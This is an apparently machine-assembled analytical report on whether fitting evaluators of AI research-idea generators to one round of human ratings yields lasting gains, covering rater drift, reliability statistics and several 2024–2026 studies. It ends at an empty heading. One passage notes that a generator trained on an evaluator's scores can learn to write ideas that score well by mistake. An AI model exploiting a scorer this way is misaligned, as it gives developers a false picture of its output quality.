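# Does tuning an AI idea generator to one round of human ratings produce lasting gains?

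## Why idea generators are tuned to human ratings, and what a lasting gain would be

An AI idea generator is a language-model system that takes a topic or a set of papers from a user and returns short research proposals. Each proposal describes a problem, a method, and usually a plan for testing the method. Many of these systems write far more ideas than anyone could read and show people only a few. Developers often base the selection on ratings that people gave to earlier ideas.

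Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a typical idea generator at Stanford for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* For each of seven topics in natural language processing, a language model searched a database of papers, kept up to 120 of them and scored them for relevance. It then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas with some of those papers in its prompt. Most of the ideas repeated one another, and a similarity check left about 200. The model ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round head-to-head tournament, and the winners went to human reviewers. The model they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, but producing many candidates and favoring those that score best is still current practice.

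### Why people rate the ideas instead of carrying them out

The obvious way to learn whether a research idea is good is to carry it out, but that is expensive. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas this way, some from a language model and some from human experts. Each idea went to a researcher, who had three months to turn it into a working project and a four-page paper. The work took 103 hours on average, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per idea before computing costs. In the 2024 study, a written review of an idea took 32 minutes and paid $25. At those rates, carrying out the 200 distinct ideas on a single topic would cost over half a million dollars, while reviewing each one once would cost $5,000. The 43 ideas were also relatively cheap to test, because the organizers had asked for projects that would fit into three months.

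The cost argument has weakened in some AI research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a benchmark score. On one task, improving the training of a small language model, it completed over 90% of the ideas when one model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Opus, both proposed and coded them. But that task came with working code to modify, a 25-minute training run and a benchmark score to beat. Proposals in sociology or biomedical engineering rarely have any of these.

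There is also no single correct research idea for a given topic, so an idea can't be tested by running it, like code, or compared with a reference, like a translation. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 105 computer science researchers to compare pairs of AI-generated ideas blind. The researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons, and their agreement with one another was moderate, about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

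Even at $25 a review, people are too slow and expensive to score every candidate idea. Between rating rounds, developers therefore use an evaluator, an automated scorer that is usually another language model, to rank the generator's ideas and select which ones people see. The evaluator is an imperfect substitute for human reviewers. Chen and colleagues tried 14 language models as judges, and the best reached 72.56% agreement with the experts on overall quality, while most stayed below 70%. The gap was clearest on feasibility, where the models had trouble spotting ideas that sound plausible but rest on weak methods.

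### The tuning loop

An evaluator that nobody has adjusted can rank ideas quite differently from the people it stands in for. When the first author of the 2024 Stanford study re-ranked the system's ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 picks matched the automatic ones. Tuning is meant to close that gap, and one pass of it goes like this:

1. The generator writes a pool of ideas.
2. People rate some of them.
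3. Developers fit the evaluator to those ratings, so that its scores come as close as possible to the human ones.
4. The fitted evaluator selects a new batch, from the same pool or from fresh ideas.
5. People rate the new batch.

If the new batch scores higher than the old one, the difference is the raw gain. The ratings from step 2 are a snapshot, meaning that people gave them on one occasion and the developers then treat them as a fixed standard. An evaluator fitted to a snapshot is called an aligned evaluator.

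Some systems also use the aligned evaluator to train the generator. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale. They fitted a separate evaluator to each researcher's ratings and froze it. They then had a small generator write eight ideas at a time and trained it towards those the evaluator scored highest, with penalties for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work. The two researchers gave no further ratings during this stage. Afterwards, each compared 30 pairs of ideas blind, with one idea in each pair from their own tuned generator and the other from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One researcher preferred the tuned generator's idea in 19 pairs, and the other did in 17.

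That is weak evidence of a gain. A fair coin would land heads at least 19 times in 30 about one time in ten, and at least 17 times about three times in ten. The rival was also a different model rather than the untuned generator, so the human choices don't show how much the tuning added. The team did compare another tuned generator with its untuned base, but a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, provided the ratings for tuning and also judged the results. It chose the tuned version in 60 of 76 pairs. Gu and colleagues list researchers' evolving preferences as a subject for future work.

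The snapshot used for tuning doesn't have to consist of ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) point to the cost of human annotation and use citations instead. They trained an evaluator on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, then used its judgments to train a generator. The process is the same as tuning to ratings, except that the training signal comes from a whole research community instead of one person's scores.

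All of this assumes that the people in step 5 judge by the same standards as the people in step 2, which isn't guaranteed even when they are the same people. The most direct test of that assumption is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), a Duke University study of one pass through the loop with 63 researchers (the number in the revised version of March 2026). The same people rated AI-generated ideas in two rounds, Wave 1 and Wave 2. Between the rounds, the team refitted the evaluator that chose the ideas to Wave 1 ratings. Each participant also rated one human-written idea that stayed the same in both waves, to check whether the raters' standards had changed.

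### What can change between two ratings

Suppose a researcher rates the same two ideas, with unchanged text, in March and again in April, on a scale from 0 to 10. Idea A is original but hard to carry out, so it scores 8 for originality and 4 for feasibility. Idea B scores 4 for originality and 8 for feasibility. In March the researcher gives originality three quarters of the weight and feasibility one quarter, so A gets ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 = 7, and B gets 5.

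| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| March | 7 | 5 |
| April, after a leniency shift | 8 | 6 |
| April, after a reweighting | 5 | 7 |
| April, with rating noise alone | 6 | 6 |

In a leniency shift, the researcher scores all the ideas higher, or all of them lower, but ranks them in the same order. In this example, both ideas gain a point. An evaluator fitted in March would still pick the idea the researcher prefers, but any new batch would appear a point better than the old one, no matter who or what chose it.

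A reweighting changes how much each quality counts. In the table, the two weights have swapped, so feasibility now makes up three quarters of the score. The two ideas still average 6, so someone watching only the average would miss the change. But their order has flipped, and the March evaluator now ranks the wrong idea first.

Rating noise follows no pattern. The researcher may have been tired, or may have read B more carefully the second time, and on another day might have given A an 8. Averaging over many raters largely cancels this noise, but not a leniency shift that most of them share. With a single rater, the cases are hard to tell apart, because noise in opposite directions could just as easily have produced the 5 and 7 in the reweighting row.

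In this report, criteria drift means a leniency shift, a reweighting, or both, but not noise. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for a change caused by grading itself. Its participants needed criteria to grade the outputs of language models, but had to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were. Some gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with their earlier grades. If that happens in a rating round, the raters' standard is already changing while the ratings are being collected, and the scores hide some of the change.

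### Three meanings of "lasting"

When someone reports that tuning made a generator better for good, the claim could be any of three, and they call for different evidence.

In the most modest sense, a lasting gain is one that survives a correction for leniency. If the researcher in the example now rates every idea a point higher, a new batch's ratings have to rise by more than a point before any of the gain can be credited to the tuning. Blind side-by-side choices, like those in TIGER, avoid much of this problem because leniency helps both ideas in the pair.

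A stronger claim is that the gain survives a change in what raters value. Side-by-side choices made on one day can't test this. The March evaluator favors original ideas. Its picks could comfortably beat the old batch in April, even with leniency subtracted, but fall behind it in September if the researcher has by then lost patience with projects that never get finished.

The third claim is that the selected ideas turn out better when someone carries them out. Ratings alone cannot establish this. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that people judge research ideas before the proposed experiments have produced anything, and that novelty, feasibility and value are separate questions. A rater's overall score combines them, and does not always weight them by how much they matter once the experiments are run. In the reviews from 2024, Si and colleagues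 found that the overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). An evaluator that copied those reviewers faithfully would give little weight to feasibility. Even if the reviewers kept the same standards for years and the gain in ratings held up fully, the chosen projects could still fail.

There is evidence for this worry. When Si and colleagues had ideas carried out, the scores of the AI-generated ones fell much further than those of the human-written ones. The later scores still relied on reviewers' judgment, but these reviewers had experimental results in front of them. Results can also improve without any gain in ratings, if a plain-looking idea earns no extra points but works.

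The relevant meaning of "lasting gain" depends on what the generator is for. A tool that suggests reading or starting points to one scientist succeeds if that scientist keeps liking the suggestions. A laboratory deciding what to work on for a year needs the third kind of gain, and higher ratings are at best weak evidence of it.

### A gain that faded and a gain that was never there

If a second round of ratings shows no gain after correction, the first gain may have faded, or there may never have been one. Education researchers have a settled way of distinguishing these cases. One evaluation, *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*, defines fade-out as a reduction in an intervention's effect size over time, which requires an effect to begin with.

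Hagen, Rogde and colleagues (2025), in *Do the Effects of a Preschool Language Intervention Last*, followed 301 Norwegian preschoolers with limited vocabularies, some in classrooms that received a 30-week language program and the rest in classrooms that carried on as usual. Right after the program, its effect on spoken language was strong, at 0.84 standard deviations. Seven months later it was still moderate to strong, but four years later it was gone. The researchers could say that the effect had faded because they had measured it while it existed. By fourth grade the children had outgrown the early tests and had to be given different ones, but the comparison was still sound because both groups took the new tests. The standard used to rate ideas may also change, but without anyone announcing it.

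Developers would respond differently to the two diagnoses. If a gain was real but faded because raters' preferences changed, fresh ratings and a refitted evaluator might restore it. If there was never a gain, the problem lies in the fitting, the pool of ideas or the evaluator, and collecting ratings more often will mostly repeat the failure. A third possibility is that the gain was small and the study had too few raters to detect it.

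In the Duke study, Zhang and colleagues call the gain from tuning "transient", which implies that it lasted for a while. But the study collected only one round of ratings after the tuning, and nobody rated the new selection as a whole while the Wave 1 standards still applied, so it could not have detected a real gain before it faded. The paper does report that the aligned evaluator came closer to the Wave 1 ratings, but this is an improvement in predicting old scores rather than in the ideas, even if one could call it a gain that was later lost.

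## How an evaluator is fitted to one round of ratings

The Duke study tested a light form of tuning. Between the two waves, Zhang and colleagues changed only the formula that ranked the ideas. They did not retrain the generator, and the pool of candidate ideas stayed the same, so any real gain had to come from selecting better ideas from that pool.

### The pool and the Wave 1 selection

For each participant, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 100 ideas, each combining two papers. One was the participant's latest research article as first or last author that other researchers had cited. The other was a highly cited paper meant to supply inspiration, which came from the participant's own department for 50 ideas (in-domain pairs) and from a different department for the other 50 (cross-domain pairs). Many graduate students and postdocs had no suitable article, so the team gave non-faculty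 participants the ideas written for their faculty advisor.

The evaluator was also a language model. For each idea, the system retrieved the closest matches from a database of papers. The evaluator received the idea and those papers, then scored the idea on eight dimensions, using the same instructions as the human raters. For each dimension, the team averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so equal odds on a 3 and a 4 gave 3.5.

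The dimensions came from a 2006 scheme for rating ideas about restaurants and tourism, and the team had a language model write scientific examples for each score. They chose the weights for combining the eight scores into one by hand. The table compares those weights with an estimate, from the first version of the paper, of what mattered to the participants. The last column gives the difference in overall quality, in points out of 10, between two ideas that are one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) apart on a given dimension and equal on the others.

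| Dimension | A high score means the idea | Scale | Hand-set weight | Link to people's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | is rare and surprising | 1–4 | 25% | 0.53 |
| Paradigm relatedness | changes a field's basic concepts or methods | 1–4 | 25% | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Effectiveness | would solve the problem | 1–4 | 15% | 0.58 |
| Implementability | is easy to carry out | 1–4 | 10% | 0.20 |
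| Applicability | addresses the stated problem | 1–4 | 10% | 0.42 |
| Acceptability | breaks no laws or social norms | 1–4 | 5% | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Implicational explicitness | makes clear what result to expect | 1–3 | 5% | 0.49 |
| Clarity | is well worded | 1–3 | 5% | 0.54 |

The hand-set weights were a poor match for people's overall ratings. A quarter of the evaluator's score depended on how far an idea broke with existing paradigms, which had no detectable link to those ratings. Clarity counted for only 5%, though it had one of the strongest links. Tuning could therefore improve the weights, but better weights can only partly make up for any errors in the evaluator's scores on the separate dimensions.

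In Wave 1, each participant saw the three highest-scoring in-domain ideas and the three highest-scoring cross-domain ideas. The hand-set weights also influenced which ideas were in the pool, because before writing the cross-domain ideas, the team used the evaluator to score trial ideas for each pair of departments and see which combinations looked promising. Refitting the evaluator could not restore combinations that this screen had steered the generator away from.

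### Fitting the evaluator to the ratings

After Wave 1, the team fitted the evaluator to 41 faculty members' ratings of six AI-generated ideas each. The team set aside a fifth of these 246 rated ideas for checking, which left about 200 for fitting.

They began by calibrating each dimension separately. If *m* is the model's score for, say, originality, the calibrated score is

*h* = *a* + *b* × *m*

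where *a* and *b* define the straight line that best predicts the human originality scores. If the model scores every idea a point too high, the line takes the point off. If the model's scores carry no information about the human ones, the slope *b* comes out near zero, and every idea gets roughly the human average.

A ridge regression then combined the eight calibrated scores into a prediction of overall quality:

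predicted quality = *c* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₈*h*₈

An ordinary regression would choose the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. A ridge regression minimizes a different total:

sum of squared errors + λ × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₈²)

The added term penalizes large weights. This helps when dimensions overlap, as originality and paradigm relatedness do. With only 200 ratings, an ordinary regression might give one of them a large positive weight and the other a large negative one because that suits a few ideas. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary regression. When it is very large, all the weights shrink towards zero and the regression predicts nearly the same rating for every idea. The team tried a range of values and chose one using the set-aside ideas.

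The calibration step does less than it seems to. A weighted sum of straight-line adjustments is still a weighted sum of the original scores, so without the penalty the regression would reach the same predictions from the raw scores. Calibration matters only because it changes what the penalty discourages. Where the model's scores barely track the human ones, the line squeezes them into a narrow range, and the regression would need a large, heavily penalized weight to use them. (If the software rescales the scores again before the regression, even this effect disappears.)

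The aligned evaluator used one formula for everyone, fitted to ratings from faculty in six departments. In the first version of the study, only 21 of the 60 people who completed both waves were faculty, so most of the people who judged the tuned system had supplied none of the ratings used to tune it. If students and professors want different things from an idea, the evaluator would serve many of its users poorly even if nobody's standards changed.

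The aligned evaluator then scored the same 100 ideas again, and each participant saw the new top three of each kind.

### What the validation figures show

On the set-aside ideas, the aligned evaluator had a prediction error of 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted all eight dimensions equally. This eightfold reduction probably reflects little improvement in judging ideas.

The paper gives no unit for the error, and 15.35 cannot be an average miss in points if the predicted and actual ratings both lie between 0 and 10. It could be a squared error. Six of the dimensions stop at 4 and two stop at 3, so their plain average can never exceed 3.75, while overall quality runs up to 10. If people rate a typical idea 6.5 overall and its dimension scores average 2.8, the equal-weights version falls short by 3.7 points, or 13.7 when squared. Adding the 1.86 that remains even after fitting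 gives about 15.6, close to the published figure. Alternatively, the equal-weights version may have added the eight scores instead of averaging them, which would give a total of about 22 and overshoot by about 16 points. On either reading, the error comes mostly from comparing numbers on different scales. This is an inference from the scales and the size of the figures, but checking the team's public analysis code would settle it.

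Adding 3.7 points to every score would remove most of the error without changing the ranking, so the mismatch of scales doesn't affect which ideas people see. The comparison is also a poor measure of progress because its baseline uses equal weights, while the Wave 1 evaluator used hand-set ones. The team used the set-aside ideas to choose λ, so the 1.86 figure probably makes the fitted evaluator look slightly better than it is.

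Correlation is more informative here because it ignores differences of scale. The first version of the paper, but not the revised one, reports that the evaluator's correlation with human ratings of the Wave 1 ideas rose from 0.193 to 0.320. If the scores follow a bell curve, the evaluator's chance of picking whichever of two ideas people rated higher rose from 56% to 60%.

Even that improvement may be overstated, because the correlation may include the ideas used in the fitting. The paper says that the error figures come from set-aside ideas, but it doesn't say this about the correlation. An ordinary regression fitted to 200 ratings with eight meaningless predictors would typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with those ratings by chance. The ridge penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

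### How large a gain to expect

A correlation can be turned into a prediction about ratings. If an evaluator's scores have a correlation of *r* with a person's ratings, an idea that scores one standard deviation above the pool's average should, on average, get a human rating *r* standard deviations above average. The ideas that the evaluator selects lie further out than that, by an average of *i* standard deviations, a quantity called the selection intensity. If *s* is the standard deviation of the person's ratings across the pool, then

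expected advantage over a random pick = *r* × *i* × *s*

The selection intensity, *i*, depends only on how selective the system is. In a pool of 50 with bell-shaped scores, the top three are typically about 2.2, 1.9 and 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so *i*, their mean, is about 1.9. With a correlation of 0.193, the Wave 1 evaluator should already have beaten random picks by 0.193 × 1.9, or 0.37 standard deviations. The aligned evaluator, with a correlation of 0.320, should have beaten them by 0.320 × 1.9, or 0.61. The expected gain from tuning is the difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

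The size of that gain in points depends on *s*. Across all 63 participants, the published reliability figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in the ratings of the control idea. That includes differences between strict and lenient raters, so the spread within one person's pool is probably smaller. If *s* is 2 points, the expected gain is about half a point on the 0–10 scale, somewhat more than the raw gain of about 0.3 that the study measured.

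That half point depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that the correlations hold across the whole pool. People had rated only the ideas that the old evaluator ranked highest. It had given those ideas similar scores, and scores that barely vary tend to correlate weakly with anything else. Under ideal conditions, a standard correction would turn a correlation of 0.193 among the top three of 50 into about 0.4 across all 50. The aligned evaluator's correlation needs correcting too, but the more its ranking differs from the old evaluator's, the smaller the correction. The true difference between the two evaluators could therefore be much smaller than it looks, or zero.

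The formula also assumes that the relationship between scores and ratings is linear, even among the best ideas. An evaluator that reliably rejects bad ideas but cannot tell good ones from excellent ones may have a decent correlation and still be of little help in choosing three ideas out of 50. The correlation also combines people from different departments. If engineers give higher ratings than sociologists and the evaluator's scores follow that pattern, the correlation goes up, but this does not help choose among one engineer's ideas. Finally, the formula assumes that the evaluator predicts Wave 2 ratings as well as it predicted Wave 1 ratings.

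Most of these problems would make the real gain smaller than predicted, so a quarter of a standard deviation is an optimistic estimate. Even if the aligned evaluator worked as reported, the effect under study would be small.

### Evaluators fitted to more ratings

A developer who wants a larger gain can collect far more ratings and fit a more flexible evaluator. The largest example is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). Bao, Wu and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists who had written preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences to judge hypotheses about the research questions in their own papers. Language models wrote the hypotheses from each paper's background and question, without its answer. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 completed usable ratings. These gave 25,139 sets of scores, about a hundred times as many as in the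 Duke fitting.

Each scientist received five hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible. After passing a short test on the criteria, the scientist rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and for how likely they would be to pursue it. Bao and colleagues converted the first three ratings into pairwise comparisons between hypotheses and used them to train a reward model, a language model that outputs scores instead of text. The model was trained to give the preferred hypothesis in each pair a higher score, with a bigger gap where the scientist's ratings were further apart. It also received the scientist's own hypotheses as input, so it could adjust to the person as well as the topic.

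A ranking of five hypotheses contains ten pairs, but the team used only four from each scientist. When they used all ten, the model put nearly 90% of the training pairs in the right order but less than 60% of new ones.

On pairs left out of its training, the final model was right 62% to 63% of the time for novelty, 57% to 66% for feasibility and 64% to 68% for probability, depending on the field. Existing general-purpose reward models were right only 47% to 55% of the time, so fitting to scientists' ratings clearly helped. The Duke evaluator's accuracy was roughly equivalent to 60%, which makes the improvement modest for a hundred times the data, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. By the same bell-curve conversion, 63% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. In a pool like Duke's, that would raise the advantage over random picks from 0.61 to about 0.76 standard deviations.

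Bao and colleagues point out that their model's accuracy is higher than the rate at which two different human reviewers agree, which was 61% in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. Those reviewers were judging whole papers, mostly in computer science. The reward model had an easier job in one respect, because its input included the views of the person whose ratings it was predicting. A fairer benchmark would be how often the same scientist puts the same two hypotheses in the same order on another day. A survey done only once cannot measure that, or how well the model would predict later ratings. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn scientists' current taste, but say that how it evolves is harder to capture.

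Fitting an evaluator to one person's ratings can produce higher accuracy. Gu and colleagues fitted a separate evaluator to each of their two PhD researchers' ratings, and the evaluators ordered 77% and 80% of new pairs correctly. Little of this accuracy came from learning individual preferences, since each evaluator also ordered about 75% of the other researcher's pairs correctly. The pairs may also have been easy to order. The five ideas for each request came from five different language models, ranging from a small open one to GPT-5.6 Sol, so an evaluator could do well by learning to recognize the stronger models' ideas.

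Large sets of ratings don't always come from people. For *LDC* (2024), an earlier system, researchers trained separate evaluators for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness on peer reviews of conference papers. Reviewers had scored novelty in 2023 but not in 2024, and had never scored feasibility or effectiveness. The language model Llama 3 supplied the missing scores, which made up much of the rating data.

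### Training the generator instead of selecting

However good the evaluator is, selection can only return the best idea the generator has already written. Training the generator on the evaluator's scores can produce ideas that were not in the original pool. In the method that Gu and colleagues used, each idea's score counts only relative to the average score of the eight ideas the generator wrote for the same request. Over many requests, training shifts the whole range of ideas the generator writes by making the features of above-average ideas more likely and those of below-average ideas less likely.

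Gu and colleagues compared a trained generator with an untuned one that wrote eight ideas, from which the fitted evaluator picked one. GPT-5.6 Terra again both supplied the ratings and judged the ideas. It preferred the trained generator's idea to the selected one in 60 of 76 pairs, exactly as often as when the untuned generator's idea was used without selection. This suggests that selection added little, although taking the best of eight (a selection intensity of about 1.4) is less selective than taking the top three of 50, as Duke did.

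The ratings account for only part of the trained generator's lead, because the training also penalized general faults, regardless of whose taste was the target. A generator trained only on those penalties and basic checks of format and length, without the fitted evaluator, still won 25 of 76 comparisons against the full version. The fitted evaluator helped, but the 60 wins overstate how much.

Tong and colleagues, who used citations instead of ratings, also tested whether fitting the evaluator mattered. They trained one set of generators with their citation-trained evaluator and another with the same kind of language model without that training. The first set did significantly better. On familiar topics, its large generator beat its own untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and its small generator did so in 76.5%.

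These margins are much larger than any the selection formula predicts for Duke, so the Duke result cannot rule out a substantial gain from heavier tuning. But heavier tuning also depends more on the evaluator's accuracy, because a generator in training can learn to produce ideas that score well by mistake, while a fixed pool of 100 ideas is likely to contain only a few.

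## How people's ratings of the same item change over time

The direct way to check whether raters keep the same standards is to ask them to rate the same text again.

### A measure for each kind of change

A leniency shift is the easiest change to measure. Researchers subtract each person's first rating from the second and average the differences. A *t*-test then compares that average with how much the differences vary from person to person. The test gives a P-value, the chance of an average at least this far from zero if there were no real shift. By convention, a result is significant when P is below 0.05.

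To detect a reweighting, researchers need ratings of many items, each with an overall score and scores on the separate qualities. A regression then estimates how much each quality counts, and lets every weight differ between the two rounds:

overall = *c* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈*d*₈ + *t* × (*s* + *v*₁*d*₁ + … + *v*₈*d*₈)

The *d*s are a person's own scores on eight dimensions, and *t* is 0 in the first round and 1 in the second. The *w*s are the weights in the first round, and each *v* is the change in one weight between rounds. If all the *v*s are close to zero, people are weighing the dimensions against each other as they did before, and *s* measures any general rise or fall in ratings.

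For rating noise, the usual measure on a long scale such as 0 to 10 is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that stays the same from one occasion to the next:

ICC = stable differences ÷ (stable differences + shared shift + individual changes)

Each term is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. The ICC is 1 if everyone repeats their first rating exactly, and about 0 if the first rating doesn't help predict the second. Some versions leave out the shared shift, so the ICC is still 1 if everyone's second rating is one point higher.

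On short scales, such as 1 to 4, researchers often use weighted kappa instead. They take the average squared difference between people's two ratings and compare it with the average after shuffling the second ratings among the participants. If the real average is 0.5 and the shuffled one is 1.25, kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.25, or 0.6. Because of the squaring, a jump from 1 to 3 counts four times as much as one from 1 to 2. Kappa can be low even when few ratings change. If nearly everyone gives the top score, shuffling produces hardly any disagreement, so a few real changes are enough to pull kappa down.

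Neither statistic distinguishes noise from real changes of mind that differ between people. If half the group becomes more generous and the other half becomes stricter by the same amount, the average stays the same and reliability falls, as it would if everyone had answered carelessly. Two ratings per person are not enough to separate these cases.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager described the same problem in 1976 in surveys that employees fill in before and after a program meant to improve their organization. Suppose employees rate their trust in management higher the second time. Their trust may have risen, which the researchers called alpha change. Or they may trust management as much as before but use the scale differently, giving a 4 to what they used to rate a 3, which is beta change. In gamma change, they now mean something else by "trust", so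 the two sets of answers no longer measure the same thing.

Alpha change, a real change in the thing being rated, is almost impossible when the item stays the same. Originality can still change because it depends on what other people have published, and a rival paper can appear within weeks. Beta change is a change in how a rater uses the scale. Its simplest form is a leniency shift, but it can also be uneven, as when a rater becomes stricter only about giving 9s and 10s. Gamma change is a change in what the rater understands quality to be. Reweighting is one example, but a rater might also redefine "originality" or begin to care about something that none of the survey's questions covers. A regression on a fixed list of dimensions can easily miss these last two changes.

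### The control idea in the Duke study

Zhang and colleagues gave each participant a control idea from a published paper that drew heavily on the participant's work but was written by others. A language model summarized the paper in the same template as the AI-generated ideas. The same summary appeared at a random position among the seven ideas in each survey, and nobody told participants that an idea would repeat.

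In the revised version of the study, 63 people rated their control idea twice, with a median gap of 23 days. The average overall rating rose by 0.44 points on the 0–10 scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, P = 0.121), so the data are compatible with no shift or with a rise of a full point. Individual changes varied so much that the average shift would need to be about 0.8 points or more for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting a 0.44-point shift would have required about 200 people.

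The inconsistency of individual raters is much clearer. The ICC was 0.586 in the version that counts a shared shift as disagreement. The published figures imply that about 59% of the variation in ratings was stable, 40% came from individual changes, and about 1% came from the shared shift. The team calculated that one person's rating would have to move by 4.4 points to give 95% confidence that the change was more than measurement error.

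This gives a rough estimate of how often the same scientist would put the same two ideas in the same order on another day, the benchmark that was missing for Bao and colleagues' reward model. The estimate depends on how widely one person's ratings spread across a pool of ideas, which we can't learn from the control idea because each participant had only one. If that spread has a standard deviation of 2 to 2.5 points and the noise is bell-shaped, the orders would match about 62% to 70% of the time. The reward model was right on 57% to 68% of pairs. The scales and tasks differ, but a fitted evaluator with that accuracy may already be close to the rate at which people agree with themselves.

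Under the same assumptions, even if the Duke evaluator predicted each person's settled opinion perfectly, its correlation with a single day's ratings would be only about 0.6 to 0.8. Its actual correlation was 0.320, so noise explains part of the shortfall but far from all of it.

### How the upward drift depends on who is excluded

The first version of the paper reported a stronger result, a systematic upward drift. The team excluded three people for extreme inconsistency from the 60 who had completed both waves. Among the remaining 57, the control idea's rating rose by 0.61 points (P = 0.005).

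The exclusion rule dropped anyone whose change in rating of the control idea fell outside the middle half of all the changes by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). Applied to the 63 people in the revised version, the same rule removes only one, and the result is a rise of 0.31 points (P = 0.226).

The revised version compares eight ways of handling outliers, but these produce only four different samples. If people gave whole-number ratings, the published means and P-values are precise enough to work out which people each rule removed.

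| Excluded | People left | Average shift | P | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 63 | +0.44 | 0.121 | 0.586 |
| One person who went up 9 points | 62 | +0.31 | 0.226 | 0.671 |
| That person and two who went down 5 | 60 | +0.48 | 0.036 | 0.718 |
| Those three and one who went up 5 | 59 | +0.41 | 0.064 | 0.738 |

Only one of the eight rules makes the drift significant. It removes two people whose ratings fell by five points but keeps someone whose rating rose by five. Removing that person too brings P back above 0.05, so the finding depends on one respondent out of 63 and is not secure.

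Excluding outliers also inflates the reliability figure, because the rules remove the least consistent people. This is one reason the first version reported an ICC of 0.721. (It also used the version of the ICC that ignores a shared shift, but the shift here is so small that the choice makes little difference.) The figure for all 63 people is the better guide to how raters behave, since a developer who collects only one round of ratings can't tell which raters are inconsistent.

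The study therefore gives good evidence that researchers rate the same idea inconsistently, but only weak evidence that they become more generous on average. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this in the revised version, calling reliability "the primary, robust finding" in the notes to the sensitivity analysis. The average drift could still be real, and it would matter a great deal if a larger study confirmed it, because a shift of 0.44 points would exceed the raw gain of about 0.3 from tuning.

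### Separate dimensions and their weights

Ratings on the eight dimensions were no steadier than the overall score. In the revised version, weighted kappa was highest for acceptability (0.628) and originality (0.602), and lowest for implicational explicitness (0.287) and clarity (0.285). These estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for clarity runs from 0.02 to 0.54, so people's second ratings may have agreed with their first only slightly more than expected by chance. Clarity's low agreement is surprising, since how well a text is worded seems easier to judge than whether the idea is original. The three-point scale may partly explain it, if most ideas got a 2 or a 3.

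None of the eight dimensions showed a significant shift in level. The smallest P-value was 0.083, for paradigm relatedness, and it rose to 0.370 after a correction for running eight tests.

The weights did not change significantly in either version. In the first, the smallest P-value for any change in weight was 0.212 after correction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people's leniency changed but the structure of their judgment stayed stable. However, the study may not have been precise enough to detect a change in the weights. Originality's weight in the first version was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.073. The difference between two such weights is at least 1.4 times as uncertain, so originality's weight would have had to change by about 0.2 to reach significance, even before the correction. If people had come to value originality a third less, the study would more likely than not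 have missed it.

The regression also estimates one set of weights for the whole group. If some participants had moved towards feasibility and others towards originality, their changes would have canceled out. This hardly matters for an evaluator that uses one formula for everyone, but it matters a lot for evaluators fitted to individual researchers, like those of Gu and colleagues, because a stable group average is weak evidence that any one person's weights stayed the same.

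### Possible causes of the shift

To look for causes, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to the overall ratings of the control idea. In the revised version, the rating did not depend significantly on any of these factors:

- the idea's position in the survey (P = 0.682)
- its context, meaning the quality of the ideas shown before it, as scored by a language model (P = 0.159)
- the number of days between the waves (P = 0.251)
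- the time of day (P = 0.310)
- whether the rater was a faculty member (P = 0.986)

With these factors in the model, the difference between the waves was also insignificant, at 0.14 points (P = 0.480). In the first version, it had been 0.45 points (P = 0.006). The team took this to mean that survey order and timing could not explain the drift and that people's criteria had probably changed, but the revised figures show very little drift.

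The test for expertise compared how high faculty and other participants rated items, not how much their ratings changed, so it doesn't show that professors' and students' ratings drift alike. The model did test whether ratings shifted more among people who waited longer, as they should if standards evolve gradually. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, but with wide uncertainty (P = 0.510).

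Context is the hardest factor to rule out. The control idea tended to get a lower rating after better ideas, which is consistent with people judging by contrast. Its rating was an estimated 0.41 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the quality of the preceding ideas, with an uncertainty range from almost a full point lower to slightly higher.

A weighted sum of each person's eight scores for the control idea strongly predicted the overall rating, and higher sums went with higher ratings (P < 0.001). The weights came from the start of each survey, when participants said how important each dimension was to them. The team hoped this weighting would separate a change in criteria from side effects of the survey. But the same person gave all these scores in one sitting, and a rater in a generous mood may raise them all together. The link shows that people were consistent within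 a session, but not what changed between sessions.

The team acknowledges that familiarity could also explain the higher ratings. A dense summary is easier to follow on a second reading, and people may rate it higher for that reason. Such an increase would come from seeing the same item again, so it would not carry over to ideas the rater had never seen.

### When grading changes the criteria

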